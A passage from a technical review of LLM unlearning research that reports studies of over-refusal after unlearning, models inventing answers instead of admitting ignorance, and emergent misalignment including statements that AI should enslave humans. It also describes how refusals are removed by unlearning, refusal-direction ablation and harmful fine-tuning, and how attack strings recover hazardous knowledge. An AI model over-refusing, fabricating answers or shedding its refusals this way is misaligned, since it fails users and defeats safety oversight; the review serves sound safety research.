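A closure of −43.4 means that the margin fell by 43.4 times the gap between the two comparison models. If that gap were half a unit of log-probability, the margin would have dropped by almost 22 units, enough to overturn nearly any refusal. GA reduced the margin this much even though its retain loss included general safety prompts. Sweeney tried six settings, including one that gave those prompts twice the weight of the forgetting term, and closure never rose above −33. A single run on a 9-billion-parameter model had a closure of −38.7.

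Subtracting a task vector for the secrets worked much better. Sweeney accepted an edited model only if it still favored refusal over compliance on at least 99% of validation prompts. The selected models ranked true secrets against decoys only slightly better than chance, with a ranking score of about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A model can evidently lose neutral facts and keep its refusals, at least when someone checks the refusals while choosing the edit.

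But these refusals were about the same projects as the secrets, so the results may overstate how much unlearning would weaken refusals of harmful requests in general. The margin also compares two fixed replies rather than measuring how often the model refuses. Showing how forgetting a book or a person's records affects safety would require a similar experiment with ordinary harmful prompts on larger models.

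### How far each method was pushed

In the MUBENCH table, GA and NPO differ in their training settings as well as their loss, so the loss may not be why NPO appears to do less harm. On Llama-2, GA ran for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, and NPO for 44 steps at 0.00001. Common optimizers such as AdamW move each weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. If Zhao and colleagues used one of these, GA could have moved each weight about 90 times as far as NPO. However, GA used smaller batches and processed only 400 examples, compared with about 1,400 for NPO.

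A rough calculation shows that the ranking in the table depends on where each method stopped. The task-vector model refused 46% of the safe XSTest prompts, and its measured jailbreak rate was 26%. If the other methods had stopped at the same level of over-refusal, and their jailbreak rates had changed linearly with over-refusal, about 31% of jailbreaks would have worked against GA, 42% against NPO and 29% against Ethos. GA would then rank above NPO. Real rates don't change linearly, so these figures are no substitute for an experiment.

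Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a way to do this properly. They mix the weights from before and after unlearning,

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

and choose α so that all the methods retain the same amount of other knowledge. They then compare how much each has forgotten.

Their measure of knowledge, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They chose this measure because its rankings held up best when they tried to recover forgotten material, for instance by briefly retraining the model or reading its internal activations.

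In the paper's main example, GA had forgotten more and NPO had retained more, so neither was clearly better. When the two were matched on retention, NPO did better. But the paper found that careful tuning could make some older variants of GA match or outperform newer methods. *GRU* (2025) uses the same procedure to compare methods at 85%, 90% and 95% retention.

Neither study matched models on refusals. Two models that retain the same facts could still differ greatly in how often they refuse, so researchers comparing safety would need to choose α using a test such as XSTest.

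### Tests of forgetting that disagree

Matching models on how much they have forgotten instead would require a reliable measure of forgetting. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that RMU and NPO had nearly the same accuracy on the forget set, although RMU was much more robust on harder tests.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that harder tests have their own problems. Many of these tests involve briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns. In one earlier experiment, RMU lowered a model's accuracy on questions about biological hazards from 64.4% to 29.9%, but training on just five retain-set examples brought it back to 62.4%. This recovery seems to show that RMU had only hidden the knowledge.

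Feng and colleagues point out that such a test can also teach the model something new. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU dataset existed, so its training data couldn't have included the dataset's invented authors. After they fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, it also did better on questions about the others. The questions evidently share patterns that make the answers easier to guess.

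Attacks that don't change the weights can have the same problem. One adds an optimized string of 100 tokens to every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Recording the correct option for 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes only about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers it appears to extract.

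To test this possibility, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorized the questions about biological hazards, then optimized a string against that copy. Adding the string to the questions raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in the original model, which had never had the extra training.

On an unlearned model, an attack string restored nearly all of the lost accuracy when scoring used the most likely answer letter, but very little when the model had to write out an answer.

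MUBENCH has a similar discrepancy. GA and NPO refuse plain forget-set requests at nearly the same rate, 95.5% and 94.9%, so a comparison matched on those requests would treat them as equally effective. Under jailbreaks they are far apart, at 1.3% and 39.3%. An attack that disguises requests as encrypted code worked 88% of the time against NPO, about as often as against the original model.

### Differences in losses, stopping rules and scoring

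Studies also use "gradient ascent" for different procedures. The KL term in the table below penalizes predictions that drift from the reference model's.

| Study | What was added to GA | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | KL term on TruthfulQA | When replies to validation prompts stopped being meaningful |
| Kale and Harris | Prediction loss on paired harmless answers | At shared settings, without tuning |
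| Sweeney | Prediction losses on skills and general safety prompts | After one pass through the data |

In MUBENCH, NPO also had the KL term, but plain task-vector subtraction had no loss on the retain set. This makes the good results of task-vector subtraction on Llama-2 more impressive, and it means the table can't show what the KL term contributed. *CALIBURN* is more informative because it reports GA and NPO both with and without such a term.

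The stopping rule can determine which kind of damage a study finds. Zhao and colleagues limited training to avoid blank or random replies, so we can learn little from their results about how easily GA makes a model collapse. They measured the over-refusal that appears before that point. The MMLU limit that Mushtaq and colleagues used would have excluded many badly damaged models, but it would have kept a model that had lost only its refusals.

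Scoring adds further uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues set out to count only explicit refusals as safe, but their classifier sorts replies into six categories, five of which count as refusals. Besides direct refusals, these include disputing the question's premise, giving both sides of an issue, adding a disclaimer and admitting ignorance. A model that answers a harmful question and adds a warning could therefore count as having refused.

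None of the six categories is for meaningless text, so the classifier has to put a broken reply in one of them. After task-vector subtraction, Vicuna answered a question about crows with the word "crow" and a series of numbers, despite the stopping rule. Human annotators scored the replies to harmless prompts and were instructed to count any attempt at an answer as compliance, however irrelevant, so even the crow reply might pass as helpful.

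In *ConceptGuard*, Llama had the same harm score after gradient ascent as before it, but the score alone can't show whether the unlearned model refused or wrote nonsense.

Finally, the models in MUBENCH date from 2023. Before unlearning, Llama-2-Chat refused 8% of the safe XSTest prompts, while the other two models refused none. It also showed by far the most over-refusal after GA and NPO. Unlearning might affect a newer model with better-targeted safety training differently.

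Model size can also change the ranking. Kale and Harris found that RMU and SimNPO were almost level on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, where the difference between helpfulness and harm was 0.26 for RMU and 0.25 for SimNPO. SimNPO led 0.41 to 0.37 at 7 billion parameters, and RMU led 0.53 to 0.41 at 32 billion. Kale and Harris describe these results as averages over three runs in one place and as single runs in another, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

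## What is lost beyond the forget set

Over-forgetting is the loss of knowledge or behaviour that was not in the forget set. It is hard to measure because testers have to guess what might be missing, and standard benchmarks cover only what their makers thought to ask. Researchers have found it in refusals on untargeted topics and in everyday knowledge. Unlearned models also tend to make up answers about the forgotten material instead of saying that they don't know.

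### Refusals on other topics

A developer may hope to make a model discuss one sensitive topic by unlearning its refusals on that topic, without changing its refusals on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested this with NPO on Mistral-7B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, the published version of a study discussed earlier. They targeted cybersecurity in some runs and "safety", meaning physical safety, in others. They used each model's own refusals as the forget set. For cybersecurity, 1,400 prompts produced 620 refusals from Mistral and 700 from Qwen. For physical safety, they drew 637 prompts from public collections.

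This approach needs no harmful answers, but as a baseline, Mushtaq and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on harmful answers written by other models. The cybersecurity answers came from an early Mistral model without safety training, and the physical safety answers came from SmolLM, a small open model.

They then scored the models on seven topics. For five, the score is the share of prompts the model refused, according to a judge model. For bias and toxicity, it is the share of replies the judge found unbiased or non-toxic, because the right reply is often not a plain refusal. For example, one bias question describes a Muslim and a Jewish person fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and a fair reply is that nobody can tell.

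These are the results for Mistral:

| Score | Original | Physical safety unlearned | Physical safety fine-tuned | Cybersecurity unlearned | Cybersecurity fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 94.0% | 36.6% | 25.8% | 64.0% | 75.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
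| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 17.0% | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Sensitive content | 22.8% | 16.7% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 96.5% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| MMLU | 59.1% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Unlearning refusals on physical safety removed 61% of those refusals and 85% of the refusals on cybersecurity. The model became almost as willing to help with cyberattacks as when cybersecurity was the target. Qwen's cybersecurity refusal rate also fell, from 93% to 13%, while its MMLU score dropped by only 0.2 points.

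The percentages understate how much the damage spread to topics that the model seldom refused in the first place. Log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of refusals to other replies) allow a fairer comparison. On that scale, Mistral's refusals fell by 3.3 on physical safety, 2.9 on cybersecurity, 1.4 on medical questions and 1.3 on privacy questions. Its refusal rate on privacy questions fell by only 18.5 percentage points, but that was two thirds of its privacy refusals.

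Targeting cybersecurity did less damage elsewhere. Refusals on physical safety fell by 30 points in Mistral and by 7 in Qwen. The largest other drop was about 10 points, in Qwen's refusals on sensitive content.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers caused damage beyond its target about as widely as unlearning did, so the problem isn't specific to NPO. When the target was physical safety, Mistral's bias score was 39.5% after unlearning and 45% after fine-tuning, while Qwen's was 62% after unlearning and 34.5% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 6.2 points, possibly because it trained Qwen to imitate a much weaker model.

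Mushtaq and colleagues found Qwen's refusals on physical safety hard to remove. When they applied NPO with LoRA, the model still refused, but in computer code. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a Python function that returned "False". When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "Forbidden" page. This resembles the squeezing effect, with probability moving from one wording of a refusal to the next most likely one. The model began to comply only when the researchers trained all of its weights.

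### How much a retain set restored

To limit the spread, Mushtaq and colleagues added an ordinary prediction loss on refusals from the other topics, along with some harmless instructions. They tried several ratios of forget to retain data and reported the best results, again with physical safety as the target:

| Score | Mistral: original | Mistral: unlearned | Mistral: with retain set | Qwen: original | Qwen: unlearned | Qwen: with retain set |
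|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0% | 36.6% | 40.9% | 98.0% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% | 93.0% | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| Medical and legal | 45.8% | 16.7% | 26.0% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Privacy | 28.0% | 9.5% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Mistral regained all of its cybersecurity refusals but only 30% of what it had lost on bias. Qwen regained about half of its lost cybersecurity refusals and none of its lost privacy refusals. The same addition worked better with fine-tuning, which brought Mistral's bias score back to 96%. It also raised cybersecurity refusals to 99%, above the original 67%, so at least part of this recovery comes from new refusal training rather than preserved behaviour. A topic missing from the retain set might gain much less.

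Mushtaq and colleagues also tried to predict the spread before unlearning. They recorded the original model's activations at layer 5 for 200 prompts per topic, because earlier work suggests that the early-middle layers begin to determine whether a model refuses. For each target topic, they found the direction along which its activations varied most, then compared the other topics' activations with that direction. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction was most similar to prompts about physical safety, while the physical-safety direction overlapped with every other topic. Unlearning had spread in much the same pattern.

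The match is promising, but it is based on two target topics and one chosen layer, with no correlation coefficient. Mistral's toxicity score hardly changed despite the overlap. The direction also reflects how prompts within a topic differ, which may have little to do with refusal.

### Whether this is emergent misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the loss of untargeted refusals "emergent misalignment", a term that comes from a rather different result. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, up from 0%. The misaligned answers included statements that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicines.

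Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to stop refusing. These models complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misalignment of the models trained on insecure code, which typically still refused explicit harmful requests. A model can therefore have either problem without the other. The unlearned models look more like the ones trained to stop refusing, judging by their refusal rates.

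The two studies also measure different things. According to its supplement, the Betley paper used a judge that put clear refusals in a separate category and rated other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, counting those below 30 as misaligned. The supplement also reports that the effect is strongest in large models and very weak in less capable ones. Mushtaq and colleagues found large effects in models with 7 billion parameters, which suggests a simpler cause, such as wording shared by refusals on different topics.

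The bias scores are the best argument for the name, because a model that picks the Muslim as the likely bomber is giving a prejudiced answer, which goes beyond obeying a harmful request. But the correct answer, that there is no way to know, sounds a lot like a refusal, so unlearning refusals could be enough to suppress it. Testing the unlearned models on the Betley questions would help show which explanation is right. Until then, "loss of refusals across topics" describes the results more accurately.

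### Holes in harmless knowledge

Testers can check for lost refusals with existing collections of harmful prompts, but lost knowledge could be about anything. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) automated the search for lost knowledge in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly, and that the forget set does not help to answer.

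The study tested four unlearning methods. It used three of them separately to make Mistral-7B-Instruct unlearn 50 harmful answers: GA with a KL term, NPO with a retain loss, and LLMU (GA with mismatched answers and a retain loss). TruthfulQA was the retain set, and training ran until the model gave no harmful replies to the forget-set prompts. For the fourth method, RMU, the study used a published version of Zephyr-7B that had already unlearned hazardous biology.

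The first questions were close to the forget set. A language model picked key words from the forgotten texts and wrote harmless questions about them. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. After filtering, 161 questions remained for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

To search more widely, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model read each question and reply, and scored the question from 0 if it was invalid to 10 if it was valid and the reply was gibberish. Between those extremes, worse replies earned higher scores. Bonuses for variety discouraged repetition. The researchers kept only questions that had scored the full 10, then removed near-duplicates and questions answerable from the forget set. That left 75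 questions for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods.

A judge then graded the answers from 1 to 10. The middle columns give the share of answers graded 1, which were usually incomplete or meaningless.

| Method | Questions near the forget set | Questions from the search | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 |
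| GA with KL term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 |

The original models got a 1 on at most 1% of any of these sets.

GA's 75.2% failure rate (121 of 161 questions) is a reasonable estimate of how often this model breaks down on harmless questions near its forget set, because the questions were not selected for having made the model fail. RMU's 98.7% (74 of 75) comes from questions that the search kept because the model had already failed them. It shows that the failures recur when someone asks again, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

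The search also showed which subjects each method damaged. RMU failed mostly on virology, vaccines and related subjects, close to the unlearned material. The other methods also failed on cooking, history and folklore. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GA model repeated the word "here". LLMU's failures were often more fluent. It answered a question about losing weight with a sentence about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba. Training on mismatched answers would plausibly produce such fluent but irrelevant replies.

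Much of the damage near the forget set came late in training. At step 600, LLMU had cut harmful replies to 4%, and the average grade on nearby questions was still 7.0, compared with 7.3 for the original model. By step 740, harmful replies had reached zero, but the average grade had fallen to 3.4. Stopping at step 600 would have saved most of this nearby knowledge, although the search could still find failures at that point.

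The training setup mattered too. When Ko and colleagues ran LLMU on all the weights, with a much lower learning rate than they had used for LoRA, 24% of nearby questions and 61% of searched questions scored 1. These are averages over three runs that differed widely.

### Why repairs opened new holes

Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by fine-tuning it on the questions it had failed. With an ordinary prediction loss, none of its answers to nearby questions got a 1 any more, but 10% of its replies to forget-set prompts were harmful again. A fresh search also found new questions, and 65.5% of the model's answers to them got a 1. With a KL loss, only 15% of the answers to newly found questions got a 1, but 90% of the replies to forget-set prompts were harmful, so this repair had largely undone the unlearning.

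They also tried starting again from the original model with the failed questions in the retain set. They did this three times, with a new search after each round:

| Round | Nearby questions graded 1 | Newly found questions graded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First unlearning | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Repair 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| Repair 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| Repair 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

A retain loss directly protects only the examples in the retain set. The weights still have to change enough to suppress the harmful answers, and the side effects can move to questions outside it. The retain set also stayed at 817 examples, so adding 700 questions from the search and its neighbourhood meant removing 700 from TruthfulQA, along with whatever protection they had provided. Performance recovered only partly even on the added questions. Among 600 that came from the search, the share graded below 2 fell from 90%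 to 62%.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because each search keeps only questions that the model fails. The column would be high for almost any model that still fails some questions, even if it failed far fewer. Running the same search on the original model would give a baseline. The swings in the other column, from 8% to 65% and then down to 28%, may also be partly due to chance, given how much the full-weight runs differed.

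### Whether models admit what they have forgotten

A model that has lost some knowledge can still respond sensibly to questions about it by saying that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* treats this as a matter of honesty, which it defines as recognising what one knows and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and stating this consistently (self-expression). On retained material, unlearning should leave both usefulness and honesty intact. On forgotten material, a model counts as dishonest if it confidently restates the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or says it doesn't know but changes its answer when someone rewords or repeats the question.

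The paper tests nine methods for unlearning WMDP's hazardous biology, mainly on Zephyr-7B. It uses about 1,200 open questions and detects refusals from phrases such as "I don't know". When a model declines, a follow-up question asks whether it is really sure it doesn't know. Multiple-choice questions get a fifth option, "I don't know". As a control, the paper replaces that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California.

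Methods related to gradient ascent did worst. The original model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly, while NPO, GA with a retain loss, and a variant of each all scored exactly 53, which suggests that these four models were giving some stock output that occasionally counted as correct. SimNPO still answered 1,332 correctly. In multiple-choice tests, these models often chose "I don't know", mostly because they preferred the last option. They chose a sentence about California just as often when it was in that position. On a second model, of about 8 billion parameters, the rates for NPO were 71.0% for "I don't know" and 71.1% for the California sentence. With the options in random order, they fell to 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

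Supervised "I don't know" training with answer preservation made the second model decline some questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. The model declined 15% of the open questions, but its accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions barely fell, from 71.1% to 70.7%.

RMU and two related methods kept general ability largely intact but rarely led the model to admit ignorance. BLUR is a version of RMU that gives more protection to retained material, and ME+GD trains the model towards equal probabilities for every token. The table gives results on Zephyr, including two attempts to add honesty afterwards:

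| Method | Declined to answer | Still declined after follow-up | Chose "I don't know" in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

The phrase detector wrongly flags about 2.3% of ordinary answers as refusals, so RMU's measured refusal rate of 1.4% is indistinguishable from zero. When the RMU model could no longer give the correct answer, it almost always gave a made-up one.

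Calling this lying goes beyond the evidence. A lie requires some grasp of the truth, and a model with scrambled knowledge may have none. Even the ideal retrained model would often make up answers. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don’t Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning, models still recognise the limits of their knowledge but become worse at expressing them. If this also holds after unlearning, some invented answers would come from models that internally recognise they don't know, which would support calling those answers lies.

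### ReVa and its limits

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) is the remedy that *Unlearners Can Lie* proposes. It starts from a model already unlearned with RMU or a similar method. The first step is to give this model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as the number of neurons in a particular John Smith's brain, with instructions to admit uncertainty. The activations just before each reply, averaged over the 20 questions, give a vector r for each layer. Further training then minimizes

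L_ReVa = average over the forget set of ‖h_θ(x) − c·r‖²

together with a heavily weighted loss on ordinary text. This is RMU's loss with the random direction u replaced by r. The best results came from aligning layer 18 of 32. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for "I don't know" training.

With ReVa, the model declined about as often as with "I don't know" training, and it stood by its refusals more often in the follow-up. The knowledge score stayed at 1,592. Over five rounds of reworded questions, however, the share declined fell from 64% to 25%. The single follow-up is also a lenient test because it is a yes-or-no question and "yes" counts as consistent, so any general tendency to say yes would raise the score.

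ReVa had almost no effect when applied directly to the original model, which declined about 2% of the questions and kept its hazardous knowledge. ReVa therefore seems to change how a model responds once its knowledge is scrambled, but cannot do the scrambling itself.

ReVa's main weakness is multiple-choice questions. The RMU model with ReVa chose "I don't know" 7.2% of the time (another table in the paper gives 3.2%), while guessing among the five options would give 20%. It got 31% of the hazardous questions right, close to chance among the four real answers, so it was mostly guessing when it could have admitted ignorance. ReVa takes its vector from the moment before a free-form reply, when an admission of ignorance would start with words such as "I don't". In a multiple-choice test the model has to produce a letter, and the training doesn't connect the vector with E, the letter for "I don't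 know".

Steering a model towards refusal could also increase over-refusal. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), unlearning that pushed Zephyr-7B's activations along a refusal vector raised its refusals of harmless instructions by 28.9 points, to 37.5%. A random vector raised them by 1 point. The refusal vector came from comparing harmful and harmless prompts, whereas ReVa's comes from unanswerable questions, so it may not cause the same increase. ReVa's high knowledge score suggests that any such effect on factual questions is small, but the score doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

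### Why a stable general score is weak evidence

An unlearning update can change a model's MMLU score while barely affecting its refusals, or the reverse. MMLU compares the probabilities of a few answer letters on harmless questions, whereas refusal depends mostly on the opening words of a free-form reply to a harmful question.

Suppose the safety-loss gradient is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and the gradient of the loss on MMLU questions is (4, −3). To first order, the update (0.06, 0.08) changes the MMLU loss by 0.24 − 0.24 = 0 and the safety loss by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. The probability of a refusal falls from 0.90 to about 0.55, but the general score does not reflect the drop. In a model with billions of weights, a stable score constrains the update in very few of the possible directions.

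Averaging hides losses of knowledge as well. MMLU has 57 subjects. If a model's accuracy on one subject fell from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, its average over subjects would drop by only 0.8 points. Other summary measures can also miss changes in a model. *Calibration vs Decision Making* (2026) found that unlearned models' confidence still matched their accuracy well, even though the models relied more on superficial word cues.

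The stable MMLU scores in the refusal experiments are weaker evidence still, because Mushtaq and colleagues had used MMLU to choose their checkpoints.

Unlearning can also remove refusals unintentionally. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small course project, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful AdvBench prompts. A published version of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology through "I don't know" training with answer preservation refused none. Its MMLU score was only 47%, so general damage to the model may be part of the reason. Answer preservation might also contribute, since it penalises "I don't know" replies to questions the model should still answer and could weaken refusals with similar wording.

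A model with a higher general score can be less safe. In the runs that targeted physical safety, the Qwen model unlearned without a retain set scored 71.5% on MMLU, and the one fine-tuned with refusals in its retain set scored 63.0%. Both lost most of their refusals on the target topic. On cybersecurity, the model with the higher MMLU score refused 13% of harmful prompts, while the other refused 75%.

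## What the damage implies about the geometry of safety training

Unlearning can remove most of a model's refusals and leave its general knowledge almost intact, so refusals and knowledge probably depend on partly different things inside the network. Researchers have looked for the difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) and in its weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt.

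### The refusal direction

A model's activations at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The refusal direction is the arrow from the average point for harmless prompts to the average point for harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that removing the component along this direction from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues extended the finding to other languages, whose refusal directions are parallel.

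In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) repeated the basic experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, while refusals of plainly harmless requests stayed at zero.

They then tested whether the same direction explains over-refusal. Their prompts asked the model to do harmless tasks with alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. For each task, they compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it answered. The resulting over-refusal directions differed from task to task. In Llama, their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the refusal direction.

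Removing the refusal direction cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it cut correct refusals by more, from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the activations separately for each task eliminated over-refusal, though correct refusals still fell to 30%.

The main analysis had only 48 over-refusals, all from two tasks, and the contrast is weaker in other models. The table shows how much of each set of task directions a single best direction captures:

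| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Qwen and Gemma, a single direction describes over-refusal almost as well as correct refusal. In a separate comparison, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma.

Work on steering vectors also suggests that one direction is not enough. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to encourage a trait, such as openness or flattery. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested such vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed towards it. Under one type of jailbreak, overlap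 with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

Removing the refusal component from each vector shrank the average change in jailbreak success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If overlap with the refusal direction caused the effect, the removal should have eliminated it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies several dimensions, or that later layers rebuild the missing component. The overlap could still predict the effect well if vectors that point away from the refusal direction also tend to point away from other directions that matter for safety.

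### How one axis could cause opposite kinds of damage

A shared refusal axis would explain why unlearning harmful answers makes a model refuse too much, while unlearning refusals makes it refuse too little. The first would move activations along the axis towards refusal, and the second would move them away from it. Prompts outside the forget set would move too, because the model places them on the same axis.

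The size of the side effect would depend on how closely over-refusal follows that axis. The earlier task-vector example assumed the same shift for harmful and harmless prompts, so adding 3 to the log-odds of refusal raised refusals of a harmless prompt from 5% to about 51%. If the harmless prompt instead responds equally strongly along its own direction, its log-odds rise by only 3 times the cosine between the two directions. Refusals of the harmless prompt then rise to 15% at a cosine of 0.41, 28% at 0.67 and 44% at 0.90.

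This picture also fits the way lost refusals spread from one topic to another, since the direction for harmful requests varies little with the kind of request.

The evidence from unlearning itself is limited because Zhao and colleagues looked for such a shift only in the top layer. A better test would measure the refusal direction at earlier layers before and after applying each unlearning method.

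### The alignment direction and the narrow safety basin

An analogous direction in weight space is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the base model its developer started from:

d = θ_chat − θ_base

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the alignment direction as the task vector of all the training the developer did after pretraining. It therefore includes changes for instruction following and style as well as safety.

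Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting weight change with d, the change from the base model to the aligned one. The cosine between the two averaged 0.0006, so they were almost exactly perpendicular. It would have been close to −1 if harmful training simply undid the alignment. A model can evidently lose its refusals without moving back towards the base model.

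Yang and colleagues also measured how far the weights could move in each direction before the model became unsafe:

| Direction | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment direction | 0.129 | 0.659 | 0.307 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The models tolerated 13 to 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along the other direction, and the researchers describe the safe region as a long, narrow basin. Its length is limited, because moving back by the full length of d turns the chat model into the base model.

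Their remedy, also called AsFT, penalizes movement out of the basin. If ΔW is the weight change during fine-tuning and ΔW_d is the part of it along d, the loss is

L = L_task + λ‖ΔW − ΔW_d‖²

For example, suppose a model has two weights, d points along the first, and fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW = (0.3, 0.4). The penalty applies only to the 0.4, so it is 0.4²λ = 0.16λ. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, AsFT cut the share of harmful replies from 35.5% to 6.9%, averaged over four tasks on Llama-2-7B. The average task score rose from 63.1 to 65.6.

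Random directions are also nearly at right angles to the alignment direction d, with a cosine of about 0.008, yet small random changes leave a model safe. Being at right angles to d therefore can't be what makes a change harmful, and these results don't show that d itself matters.

If d is a single direction among billions, almost all of any update lies outside it, so the AsFT penalty is close to an ordinary penalty on distance from the starting weights. Yang and colleagues also tested penalizing only movement along d, and the model stayed just as harmful. They take this as support for the basin, but the result would be the same if the weights hardly moved along d anyway. A comparison with a plain distance penalty would help to decide between these explanations, but they didn't include one.

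### Where low-rank safety updates go

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared safety updates with the model's existing weights. They used 4,000 jailbreak prompts to train three chat models to refuse, either adding low-rank matrices with LoRA or changing all the weights. They then used singular value decomposition to find the eight input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly, and the eight for its update. The largest cosine between a direction from the matrix and one from the update was typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

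A low cosine means ordinary inputs hardly trigger the update. If an update responds to a single input direction, inputs at cosines of 0.1 and 0.4 to that direction get one tenth and four tenths of the maximum effect. The models' abilities changed accordingly. Training Llama 3.1 8B only on safety data lowered its MMLU score from 54.5 to 53.5 with LoRA and to 9.3 with full fine-tuning. Both versions became very hard to jailbreak.

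LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so the size of the update doesn't explain the difference. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates on finance and code. These updates overlapped more with the model's main directions than the safety update did, and they harmed its general abilities more.

The measurement covers only eight leading directions out of thousands, so an update could still interfere elsewhere. It also describes a LoRA patch added to models that already had safety training. Refusals from the developer's own training may be less isolated, especially if that training changed all the weights, so unlearning might disturb them more than it would disturb the patch.

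### Why a random update should do little harm

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning damages safety at all if safety depends on only a small part of weight space. Their argument starts from a model at the minimum of its safety loss. A small weight change u then raises the loss by about

½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's output probabilities on safety prompts change in each direction. If F is large in only d directions out of n weights (d is now a number, not the alignment direction), those directions form the safety subspace, and movement outside it has almost no effect.

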